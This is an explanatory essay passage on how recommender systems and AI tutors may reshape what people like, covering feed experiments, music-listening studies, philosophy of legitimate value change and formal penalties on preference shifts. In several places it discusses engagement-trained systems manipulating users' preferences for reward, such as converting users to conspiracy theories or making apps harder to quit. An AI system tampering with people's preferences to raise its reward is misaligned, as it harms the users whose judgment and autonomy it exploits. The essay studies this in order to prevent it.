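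Both experiments changed the feeds of existing users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such tests can miss influence that has already happened. Recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and a few months of different sorting won't undo that. Even a chronological feed contains posts that other people found through their own recommendations and then shared. This is a good reason not to treat the null results as proof that feeds are harmless, but it doesn't make them evidence of influence.

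Some bigger or more targeted changes did have effects. People who left Facebook for a while in 2018 became less polarized, although leaving also cut them off from everything else on the site. In another experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those users felt about their political opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts with 9,386 social media users, and four were designed to reduce polarization. In these cases the researchers chose which way they hoped to change people, as a teacher does.

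Research on YouTube has mostly looked at what the site recommends and what people watch. Some audits traced paths to radical channels through its recommendations, while other studies found little evidence that it traps people in filter bubbles. Neither result shows whether anybody's tastes changed, because a feed can show people more of something without making them like it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites research finding that X's algorithm amplifies divisive posts that users say they don't want.

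### When the recommender changes instead of the person

If people still behave differently after an experiment ends, their preferences haven't necessarily changed, because the recommender may have changed what it shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, and the recommender learned from their behaviour. The recommender then changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and they stayed more engaged after the campaign was over. The researchers argue that the pattern of these changes points to learning by the recommender, and that persuasion or novelty alone wouldn't explain it.

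Suppose Finley's school holds a jazz week, and Finley watches a few jazz videos for homework. The app might keep recommending jazz for months. Finley would watch some of it, because people watch some of whatever a feed offers. The viewing log would then seem to show a growing interest in jazz, even though the only lasting change might be in the app's estimate of Finley's tastes.

The X experiment has a milder form of the same problem. People chose which accounts to follow, but those accounts also determine what they see next. If their opinions stay changed because the same posts keep arriving, those opinions might change back once the posts stop.

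### Listeners who chose a new genre

Studies of music listening come closer to the question of how people acquire a taste. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, built a tool to help Spotify users get to know a genre they were curious about. Each participant picked one of 13 genres from a list that put those furthest from their current taste at the top. The tool then made a playlist by scoring songs from that genre:

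score = w × match with the listener's taste + (1 − w) × match with the genre

Someone exploring jazz would get jazz similar to what they already play if the personalization weight, w, was high, and typical jazz if it was low. The researchers randomly assigned each person a first playlist with w set to 0.8 or 0.2. From the second session on, people could adjust w with a slider. 338 people completed at least two sessions, and 251 completed all four over six weeks.

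The first playlist had a small effect on where people set the slider a week later. The effect faded in later sessions as people tried other settings. They also listened less over the weeks. About 86% played the first playlist at least twice, but only 55% played the third that often.

Liang and Willemsen checked whether tastes had moved by comparing people's most-played Spotify tracks with typical tracks from their chosen genre on four measured qualities, such as how energetic or acoustic a song is. Most distances between the two were between 0 and 1, and the average fell by 0.034 over six weeks. The researchers acknowledge that something other than the tool could have caused this small change, because everyone in the study used the tool.

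There are other reasons to doubt that tastes changed. The researchers had asked people to listen to the playlists, so those songs could have entered their most-played lists even if their tastes stayed the same. People who used Spotify daily moved less towards the genre they had picked, as we would expect if the playlists made up a smaller share of what they heard. Many participants had also picked genres far from their usual listening, so ordinary fluctuations would tend to bring their listening closer to those genres.

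The first playlist was chosen at random, which allows a fairer comparison. People who started with songs typical of the genre moved further towards it than people who started with songs close to their existing taste. When the genre was very different from their usual music, they also found the typical songs more satisfying and helpful. A recommender that stays close to people's existing taste may therefore be less useful to somebody who wants to learn to like something new. But these people had chosen to explore a genre, as Daniel did, so the result may not apply to Finley, who hadn't.

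Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) chose electronic music and sent daily recommendations of it for 12 weeks to 110 people in southern Europe who mostly didn't know or like the genre. Participants became more open to listening to it, and the researchers suggest that particular levels of variety in the recommendations were responsible. Openness is an attitude, though, and many people who are open to electronic music never choose to listen to it.

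According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*, people who took up streaming were playing 49% more music on digital platforms and listening to 32% more artists six months later. They chose to start streaming, perhaps because they already wanted to hear more music. The increase in artists may also mean only that they were sampling more, like the Pinterest users who skimmed many subjects and were less likely to come back.

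Kim and Askin devised a measure that separates sampling from lasting change. They compare what a person plays in one month with what the same person played in the six months before and the six months after:

resonance = difference from the past − difference from the future

Suppose a listener plays a lot of jazz in March, and that month's listening differs from her earlier listening by 0.6. If she then goes back to her old favourites, March will also differ from the following months by about 0.6, so its resonance will be about zero. If she keeps playing jazz and the later difference is only 0.1, the resonance will be 0.5. Resonance is a much better sign of a new taste than the number of artists she tried. But a music service that learned from her March listening would probably keep recommending jazz, which could also raise the resonance.

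### AI help, enjoyment and giving up

Studies of AI in education address interest and motivation more directly. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when they learned with AI. The effect probably depends largely on what the AI leaves for the person to do. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people can be less satisfied and produce worse work if they play only a passive part in the early stages of a creative task.

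Early enthusiasm may also fade. Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed 23 third-graders who used an AI-based maths platform for a semester. The platform chose problems to suit each child and included games and quests. On a 1-to-5 scale, the children's average interest in maths rose from 3.38 to 3.60 after a month, then fell to 3.46 by the end of the semester, which wasn't reliably different from the starting level. The children who were least interested at the start showed no reliable change at any point. Average test scores rose from 54 to 73 out of 100.

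With so few children and no comparison class, the platform may not have caused any of this. One boy said he solved many problems so that he could finish the quests, and that he liked maths class because he could play games. Dewey would have wanted to know whether the boy was becoming interested in maths or only in the games, and finding out would require taking the games away.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, some participants worked through a set of problems with a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked, and the rest worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so skipping was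 a fair sign that they didn't want to try.

| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the chatbot. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance. The effect on solving problems appeared in all three experiments.

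In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. These two subgroups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those less willing to make an effort may have been more likely to ask for answers.

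Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. If so, a chatbot could make a subject more pleasant while weakening the persistence people need when the subject gets difficult. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and had no follow-up, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next day. They also weren't about interest, since participants solved fraction problems for a few dollars and few would have pursued fractions for enjoyment.

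### Do people carry on without the system?

Real systems can change what people think and perhaps what they like, but the changes researchers have measured over weeks or months are mostly small. Their direction depends on the system. X's feed moved people towards the conservative posts it promoted, and the music tool moved them, if at all, towards a genre they had picked themselves. The evidence that such changes last is weaker. In the maths class, about two-thirds of the early gain in interest had disappeared by the end of the semester, and on X the researchers inferred that the changes lasted by comparing two different groups of people.

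The studies also differ in whether people still had the system when researchers measured the change:

| Study | What researchers measured | When | Was the system still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political attitudes and accounts followed | After about 7 weeks | Yes |
| Liang and Willemsen | Most-played tracks | After 6 weeks | Yes |
| Lee | Interest in maths | After 1 and 4 months | Yes |
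| Liu and colleagues | Problems solved and skipped | Minutes after AI help ended | No |

The best sign that people have an interest of their own is that they pursue it without the system that introduced them to it, but almost nobody has checked whether they do. Researchers who tracked attitudes, tastes or interest left the system in place, and those who removed it measured performance and effort instead. Liang and Willemsen came fairly close. In each session, 27% to 32% of their participants said they had used the playlist to find other songs or artists, though often through Spotify's own recommendations.

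One experiment touched on changing tastes. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students randomly chosen to be allowed AI enjoyed the work 11% more than the others and scored 7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

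The students didn't know that the second session would include another test, so anyone who read more about the topic in between probably did so out of curiosity. Only 5%, about ten students, had looked anything up. The groups didn't differ significantly, but with so few students, only a very large effect of AI would have shown up. The students had also spent barely half an hour on a topic that the researchers assigned at random. On most accounts of how interest develops, that is far too little time to expect much to come of it.

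## When a change in what someone wants is legitimate

If someone took the app away from people like Finley, which is the missing experiment, and found that they kept going to concerts, that would be good evidence that they had an interest of their own. It wouldn't settle whether the app had changed them in an acceptable way. Elsa might go on loving jazz for years after leaving the cult, and most people would still object to how she came to love it. Philosophers have proposed several ways of telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, but the cases of the jazz lovers raise problems for all of them.

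### Ammann's argument

Ammann calls a change in what someone values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way. The word comes from political philosophy, where people can accept a government as legitimate because it won a fair election, even if they think it governs badly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people value can change.
2. Some of these changes are acceptable and others aren't.
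3. Knowing what a person values now doesn't tell us which kind of change it was.
4. So the way the change came about matters.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

Some people deny that basic values ever change. On their view, Finley always valued pleasure and has simply discovered that jazz provides it. Stigler and Becker would similarly say that Finley's tastes stayed the same. Ammann replies that anybody can explain away a change by supposing a deeper, fixed value. Knowing that Finley seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether Finley will come to like jazz, or explain why. Supposing that the adult's values were in the child all along doesn't help either, since a child who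 hates violence could grow up to be a pacifist, or to want a powerful state that keeps the peace by force. The dispute matters little here, because even if Finley has only found a new source of pleasure, the app has changed how they spend their evenings, and they can still ask whether it did so fairly.

Others accept that values change but doubt that some changes are worse than others. People absorb the values of nearly every group they join, including schools, offices and families, and they rarely complain. Ammann uses Elsa's case to show that some changes are plainly unacceptable. But Elsa is drugged and coerced, which is wrong whether or not it affects her taste in music, so our disapproval may have nothing to do with the jazz. A better test would be an inaudible and otherwise harmless sound, played in a railway station, that makes everybody who hears it love jazz. Nobody would be hurt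 or threatened, but most people would probably still feel that the commuters had something to complain about. That intuition is weaker than the one about Elsa, but it's the one that matters for apps, because they don't drug anybody.

Ammann looks beyond the new preference because a change in values also changes the standard for judging it. Before he changed, Daniel might have called a month of jazz a waste of time, and afterwards he would call it time well spent. This reasoning is convincing for jazz, but if someone comes to enjoy tormenting animals, the new preference is enough to condemn the change, however freely they came by it. The philosopher Agnes Callard goes further. She told the interviewer Richard Marshall that nobody can aspire to bad values, because aspiring is a kind of learning and people can't learn what isn't so. If she is right, we can't fully separate how someone changed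 from what they ended up valuing. Ammann's claim holds best for things that it's fine either to like or not to like. Most of what a video app promotes is of this kind, but Bob's conspiracy theories aren't, because they can be false.

The argument shows that the process matters, but not what makes a process acceptable. A fourth case that few people would condemn helps here. Grace, an invented example, is eight when her parents start making her practise the piano for half an hour a day. She complains for years. When she is thirteen, they let her decide whether to continue, and she does. At twenty, she plays for pleasure and is glad they insisted.

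| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they agree beforehand? | To try, yes | To join, perhaps | Only to use the app | No |
| Do they approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Presumably | Yes |
| Could they steer or stop the process? | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Not until thirteen |
| Did reasons to love the music change them? | Yes | No | Unclear | More and more |

### Agreeing in advance

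If a recommender could predict how a video would change someone, it could ask their permission before showing it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose this and compare it to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch. The idea is sensible for effects that people already understand. For example, plenty of users would decline videos likely to make them dislike their own bodies.

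It works less well for things that people don't yet understand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all done it and say it's wonderful. But you can't know what it would be like for you, and afterwards you would have a vampire's preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you what something is like, in a way that nothing else could, and changes your core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a child.

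Her critics think that people can know more than this suggests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling knows a good deal about being a parent. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a reasonable guess about how a yellow one tastes. And if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, you can sensibly decide to look without knowing what is inside. Paul answers that most people want to base such decisions on what the experience will be like for them, and that someone who chooses on those grounds isn't doing so.

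Coming to love jazz is surely more like trying a new grape than like becoming a vampire. But large changes can come in small steps. The encyclopedia gives love as an example. Smiling at an acquaintance doesn't change either person, nor does having coffee or dinner together, yet after some decades the relationship has changed both of them greatly. A feed works in steps at least as small. Finley agrees to each clip by watching it, but never gets to consider the month of viewing as a whole.

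Daniel couldn't have given informed consent either, since he didn't know what loving jazz would be like. His case still seems fine, and Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, helps explain why. She calls the work of acquiring a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp "aspiration". An aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which combine a motive she already has with a better reason that only her later self will fully understand. For example, a student who wants to love classical music enrols in a music appreciation class and listens partly because she wants a good grade. She is embarrassed that the grade matters to her, because she is trying to become someone who listens for the sake of the music.

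Callard developed this account partly to answer a puzzle she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values a person already has, they haven't really changed. If it doesn't, it must have come from chance or from outside, so they didn't change themselves. Callard thinks people can also start with a partial grasp of a value and work towards a better one. Daniel suspected that the music had something in it he couldn't hear, and he judged his own listening against that of the person he hoped to become. He agreed to search for what he was missing, and he agreed again each time he went to another concert.

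Finley wasn't searching for anything. Callard told Marshall that drifting doesn't count as aspiring, and that a young person who goes to Europe to "find herself" isn't an aspirant unless she is looking for something more specific. But Callard allows that aspiration can start by accident. Someone who happens to be in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, might feel a spark of interest and then work for years to develop it. Finley's videos could have provided such a spark, and the concerts and books could have been the start of the work. Callard also suspects that nobody acquires a value completely passively, though she admitted to Marshall that she didn't yet have an argument for this.

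According to Callard, aspirants rely heavily on teachers and mentors at first, then less and less, like a child learning to ride a bike. A system trained only for engagement is rewarded for supplying immediate reasons to continue, such as another funny clip, and gets no extra reward when someone stops needing them. Callard also criticizes universities that treat students as consumers who arrive knowing what they want, since education is partly meant to give them new desires. A company that defends its feed by saying it gives users what they want makes the same assumption, and its defence leaves out people like Daniel.

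### Approving afterwards

If newcomers can't judge in advance, perhaps we should ask them later. Asking later is a common test for nudges, which are designs that steer people towards one choice while leaving the others open. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) says the test works if people already had clear preferences and the nudge helped them get what they wanted, or if it helped them with a problem of self-control. The test gives no clear answer if people would have been content with either outcome, or if the nudge itself produced the preference they now judge by.

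Paul's vampires have this problem, because they like being vampires. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test has no unique answer for life-changing decisions, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think some measure of welfare might settle the choice, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Parents of deaf children face this problem when they decide about cochlear implants. A child may grow up glad to belong to the hearing community or to the deaf community, but being glad of one life doesn't show that the other would have been worse.

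Grace's gratitude has the same weakness. If her parents had made her play chess, she might now be just as grateful for that. Elsa's approval is worth even less, because the techniques that made her love jazz would have made her approve of loving it. Likewise, if the videos converted Bob, he would recommend them.

When a system changes what someone wants, their regret is more informative than their approval, because the system had every opportunity to make them content with the change. Regret isn't conclusive, since people can also regret things in a low mood or under pressure from friends. But a company that hears only from satisfied users learns very little about whether it should have changed what they want.

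People can also come to approve of what they have because they have stopped considering the alternatives. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted unintentionally to fit the available options. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from learning by trying the alternatives. One clue is whether the preference changes back. Someone who has lived in both the city and the countryside and learned that they prefer the city will still prefer it after moving away. If their preference switches every time they move, they have probably adapted.

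A feed that offers only three-minute clips could produce adaptive preferences. Its users might lose their appetite for whole concerts and sincerely say that they prefer clips. Since a recommender controls what people see, it can raise engagement by making them content with whatever the company has plenty of. Elster's clue suggests offering users whole concerts again, for long enough to get used to them, and seeing what they choose.

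The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that we should ask people about how a preference developed as well as about the preference itself. On his account, a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Their acceptance counts only if nothing inhibited their ability to reflect, and if they are minimally rational and not deceiving themselves. Elsa's acceptance doesn't count, because the cult's methods damage the capacity she would need to judge them. Grace probably passes the test, since at twenty she can look back clearly on the arguments about practising.

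If Finley were shown every jazz clip from that first month, with a note explaining that the app had picked it because similar clips had held their attention, they might not mind, or they might feel used. Training for engagement gives a system no reason to avoid shaping people's preferences in ways that would dismay them, as long as they never look back at how it happened. Christman's test also has a weakness, because Finley would have to judge the history by standards that it may have helped to form. And it isn't always obvious from outside whether someone's reflection has been inhibited or they just disagree with us.

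### Being able to steer or stop

Ammann's own criterion is self-determination, which covers how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel chose to keep listening and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then took away much of her ability to leave.

This has an advantage over informed consent, because someone who can't know where a change will lead can still keep the option of reversing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommends making big decisions more reasonable by easing into them, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

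Ammann leaves Finley's case undecided. Finley had no prior hunch about jazz, commercial incentives shaped the recommendations, and such apps can encourage compulsive use, all of which weakens a person's control. But an app has far less control over its users than a cult has over its members. Ammann is less forgiving in the essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, which draws on what Hardt and colleagues call performative power, a firm's ability to change the behaviour of the people its algorithm serves. A firm with a lot of this power can steer its users towards more profitable behaviour rather than only predict what they will do. Ammann calls the resulting changes in values illegitimate because people take no meaningful part in them and find it harder to change course.

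Taken literally, that would count against Finley's app too. The two verdicts are compatible if Finley's reading and concert-going amount to taking part, or if the app never steered Finley for gain. A researcher who commented on the essay similarly argued that most recommenders at the time optimized only for the next click, and that if they made people's tastes more alike, this was probably a side effect, as when television changed how people got their information. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the pressure can also come from the company and the market around an algorithm. That seems right, since companies also choose between versions of a feed by how many people come back.

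Grace couldn't steer or stop her lessons for five years, so the early ones look illegitimate by this criterion. But parents may hold control on a child's behalf if they hand it over as the child becomes able to use it, which is a better answer than limiting the criterion to adults. Grace's parents handed it over when she was thirteen, and their conduct would look much worse if they had kept forcing her until she left home.

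The criterion also needs adjusting for adults. Someone who signs up for a month-long language course where the teachers ban English has given up the ability to back out, but did so deliberately and for a good reason. Finley could always close the app, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people keep watching after they have had enough, so leaving may still be hard. A system trained only on engagement loses reward whenever a user leaves, so training will tend to remove whatever makes it easier to stop, unless the designers protect it.

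### Reasons, and carelessness about them

A good teacher and a conditioning experiment can both leave a person fond of jazz. The teacher points out how the drummer is answering the soloist, and the pupil can then hear it and perhaps decide that it isn't very interesting. An experimenter might instead give someone a chocolate whenever jazz comes on, but that method would work just as well for the sound of a dishwasher, whereas teaching depends on there being something in the music to hear.

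This criterion distinguishes Daniel from Elsa more clearly than the others. The features of the music changed Daniel's mind, whereas the cult could have made Elsa love almost anything. It also makes sense of Grace's history. She practised at eight because her parents insisted, but by thirteen she presumably had reasons of her own, such as a piece she wanted to be able to play.

Whether the change in what Finley wants is legitimate depends a lot on what was in the videos. A clip explaining why a famous solo works gives the viewer a reason to like it, while a clip that relies on a charming presenter and a cliffhanger mostly doesn't. Both could earn the same reward and produce the same record in the viewing log. Even an interview might not settle the question, because people are good at inventing reasons for tastes they acquired in other ways.

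Reasons can't be necessary for every acceptable change, either. People love songs because they first heard them during a happy summer, and nobody thinks that illegitimate. The demand for reasons makes more sense as a limit on what one party may do to another. The philosopher Michael Klenk develops this idea in a 2022 paper on online manipulation. On his view, someone manipulates a person when they try to get that person to do, think or feel something and choose their method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons to do so. The manipulator doesn't have to lie or hide anything.

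Other definitions are stricter. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission. By that definition, nobody manipulated Bob if the engineers had no idea what their system would learn. Klenk's definition fits such cases better, though it still requires an aim, and it's debatable whether a recommender has aims. But the company certainly aims to keep people watching, and if it picks its method by engagement alone, it has ignored whether the method gives them any reason to watch.

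A careless influence can therefore give people excellent reasons by luck. If explanatory videos happened to hold attention best, Finley would get a good education in jazz from a company that hadn't considered whether they were learning anything. Critics could fairly say that Klenk's definition covers too much, including a shop that plays cheerful music because it increases sales. He could accept this and add that some manipulation is trivial. Preference tampering is narrower than manipulation in his sense, because it requires that training selected the influence for its effect on reward.

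### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think that studying causes alone will never separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some users like the way a recommender is changing them. They want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about what changes their preferences, and Ashton and Franklin call these wishes "preference-change preferences". Somebody might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances but appalled to acquire it from subliminal advertising.

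This works very well for Daniel, who wanted to love jazz. A recommender given that goal could have helped him, while one that stuck to his existing tastes would have got in his way. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a system could tell users what it has inferred they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, and let them say whether that matches what they want for themselves. If it doesn't, the system could treat the viewing as an anomaly instead of recommending more.

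Finley, however, had no opinion about jazz and probably none about whether to become someone who loves it. Most people have few settled wishes about what they might come to like. A system that could introduce only things people already wanted to like would rarely introduce anything new.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change the underlying preferences with the user's full approval. They argue that meta-preferences are relatively stable, since passing a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. That stability offers some protection, but nobody has shown how well it would withstand a system rewarded for overcoming it.

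One could check the meta-preferences against higher-level preferences, and Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, but each new level is open to the same doubt. Callard raises a version of this problem against philosophers who explain a person's real self by what that person endorses. Harry Frankfurt, for example, contrasts an addict who rejects the desire for a drug with one who approves of it. Callard asks, "Who endorses the endorser?" because, she points out, people can only endorse things by using values they already have.

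Counting only the meta-preferences people had before they met the system might help. This would stop the system from shaping the preferences used to approve its influence, but it would also let people's earlier selves veto later changes, and those earlier selves can be wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. Fearing that wealth will corrupt him, he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may be guarding against corruption, or he may be ruling out a change that comes with maturity, and his wife can't tell which from the instruction alone. Formal rules for AI systems have to make a similar choice about whose endorsement counts. Meta-preferences are useful evidence when people have them, but they can't replace looking at how a change came about.

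### The harm of keeping people as they are

Ammann argues that leaving people's preferences as they are can also wrong them, even if a cautious company might consider it the safest policy. A society that systematically or arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would be treating them badly, even if it never changed anybody's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar argument by Farbod Akhlaghi that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience in order to find out who they will become.

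Ammann gives the example of George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant chooses whatever best fits George's existing values, or whatever makes him most predictable, he may never come across anything that could change him. Liang and Willemsen's music experiment is consistent with this worry. Listeners who began with songs close to their existing taste moved less towards the genre they had said they wanted to explore.

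People can also lose the ability to revise their values by measuring them too neatly, a point for which Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once a value has a number attached, people pay attention to what the number captures and stop noticing the rest. Students who care about their grade average may lose touch with the curiosity that brought them to university. Somebody who starts learning Polish to talk to their grandmother might end up doing the easiest lesson available to protect a 400-day streak. This narrow attention also makes them less likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

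An app doesn't wrong people merely by not showing them jazz, and no one blames friends for not mentioning it. The complaint is more serious if a single system controls most of what a person comes across, or if it withholds things because they might lead the person elsewhere. Training for engagement gives a system an incentive to withhold things in this way whenever a new interest would take people away from the app.

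### Can a system cultivate by accident?

Finley's case raises two separate questions, namely why the influence occurred and what it did to Finley. The answers can combine in four ways:

| Why the influence occurred | The person can pursue, judge and drop the interest without the system | The person is easier to hold and less able to judge or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected it because changing people raised the reward | An app turns people into jazz lovers because jazz lovers watch more, and they learn enough to manage without it | An app turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because converts click more |
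| Something else, such as chance or a wish to help | A random feed shows somebody a drummer whom they follow for life, or Grace's parents insist on the piano | A random feed happens to get somebody into the habit of scrolling all night |

The difficult case is an app that turns people into independent jazz lovers because training rewarded that change. The app tampers with their preferences, because training took no account of their reasons or their good. It also cultivates an interest, because they can now enjoy jazz without the app.

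An indifferent system can cultivate an interest, just as a piano teacher who cares only about fees does when pupils learn to play and come to love it. Indifference becomes a problem when earning fees conflicts with the pupil's learning, for instance when the pupil is ready for a better teacher. Even a greedy teacher may then feel some shame or worry about their reputation, but a policy trained only on engagement has nothing in its reward to weigh against keeping the user engaged.

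An engagement-driven system can therefore cultivate an interest by accident, but only as long as people's independence doesn't reduce their use too much. How long that lasts will vary between subjects. People in the early phases of an interest depend on whatever introduced them to it, so helping them develop it may well increase their use. People with a well-developed interest have clubs, teachers and concerts. The app still gains from their independence if they also come back to look up recordings, but if they mostly leave, training will favour whatever keeps people at the previous stage.

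Accidental cultivation will also favour interests that are fun from the first clip, since training on immediate reactions doesn't reward teaching. Such training might well produce someone like Finley, but hardly ever someone like Daniel.

Suppose Finley finds out that the app promoted jazz because users who took up jazz watched more. That would be a good reason to complain to the company, and perhaps to reconsider how much Finley cares about the music, but not to stop going to concerts. Similarly, people who resign from a job they should never have taken don't give up the lasting friends they made there.

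## Formal rules for limiting an AI's influence on preferences

Training an AI system requires an objective to maximize or a constraint to satisfy, so several researchers have tried to express acceptable influence as a formula. A useful rule would stop a system from turning a user into a conspiracy theorist to get more clicks, but would still let it help a user learn to love jazz. Most of the proposals prevent the first only by also preventing the second.

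### Penalizing departures from a "natural" course

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change users. The company can then train the recommender to avoid changes the company has no reason to trust.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. It represents a person's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item they choose as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that person, written xₜ · uₜ. A neural network estimates a person's next preferences from what earlier recommenders showed them and what they picked. The researchers assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more, so each estimate implies a prediction about the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions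 fit the choices people made. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it pick items for a simulated user, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat.

They also need something to compare the predicted preferences with. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything available and had full control over what they watched. No such person exists, so the researchers use a recommender that picks at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. The distance from the natural course is:

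D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(new) − xₜ · uₜ(natural)]

Both terms measure the value of the items the person chose under the new recommender. The first uses the preferences they developed under that recommender, and the second uses the preferences they would have developed under the random one. Suppose Finley watches ten jazz clips, each worth 0.9 to Finley now. If each would have been worth 0.2 to Finley after using the random recommender instead, D is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7.

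The formula covers only what people choose, so it can miss the loss of other interests. If a feed of short clips destroyed someone's appetite for whole concerts but left them exactly as fond of clips as they would otherwise have been, D would be zero.

In training, the recommender earns reward for items that the person values now, would have valued at the start and would have valued on the natural course:

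E[xₜ · uₜ(new) + ν₁ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂ xₜ · uₜ(natural)]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the other two versions of the person count. The researchers gave all three equal weight and tested the method on simulated users, who tended to adopt whatever tastes their feed made convenient. Users with certain tastes also behaved more predictably, which gave a recommender a reason to move everyone towards those tastes. The table shows how each version of the user valued the items, with small rounding differences in the totals:

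| Policy | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy pushed users' tastes into one small region and scored 35% worse than the myopic policy, which optimized one step at a time. The myopic policy in turn scored 40% worse than the penalized one. But the researchers scored the policies on the same total they had trained the penalized policy to raise, so it was bound to do well if training worked at all. A more informative result is that the penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalized long-horizon policy, leaving it about 8% below the myopic policy's. The paper describes the loss as slight, though a company might not consider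 it so.

The researchers also trained and scored policies using only the network's estimates, as a real company would have to. The penalized policy still scored higher. However, the network estimated the unpenalized policy's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so its errors made the policy that most needed to be caught look better than it was.

The penalty would discourage Bob's conversion unless a random feed would have converted him anyway. It would also discourage Daniel's progress, since on a random feed he would probably have stayed bored by jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies, because no list of safe changes is likely to be complete. A random feed also reflects the company's library, so it isn't neutral. If half the videos in that library promote conspiracy theories, becoming a conspiracy theorist may be the "natural" course.

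### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to ensure that a system gains nothing by causing change, instead of penalizing the change itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and give a person's political beliefs as an example.

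In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram of a news feed, one path runs from a recommendation, through the user's later opinions, to later clicks. A path-specific objective leaves that path out of the calculation. Write U for the total reward and Z for the user's preferences. Ordinary training scores an action a by

U(a, Z(a))

where Z(a) is how the user's preferences would develop after that action. A path-specific objective scores it by

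U(a, Z(default))

where Z(default) is how they would have developed after some default action. The system gets credit for everything else that its action achieves, but none for changing the user.

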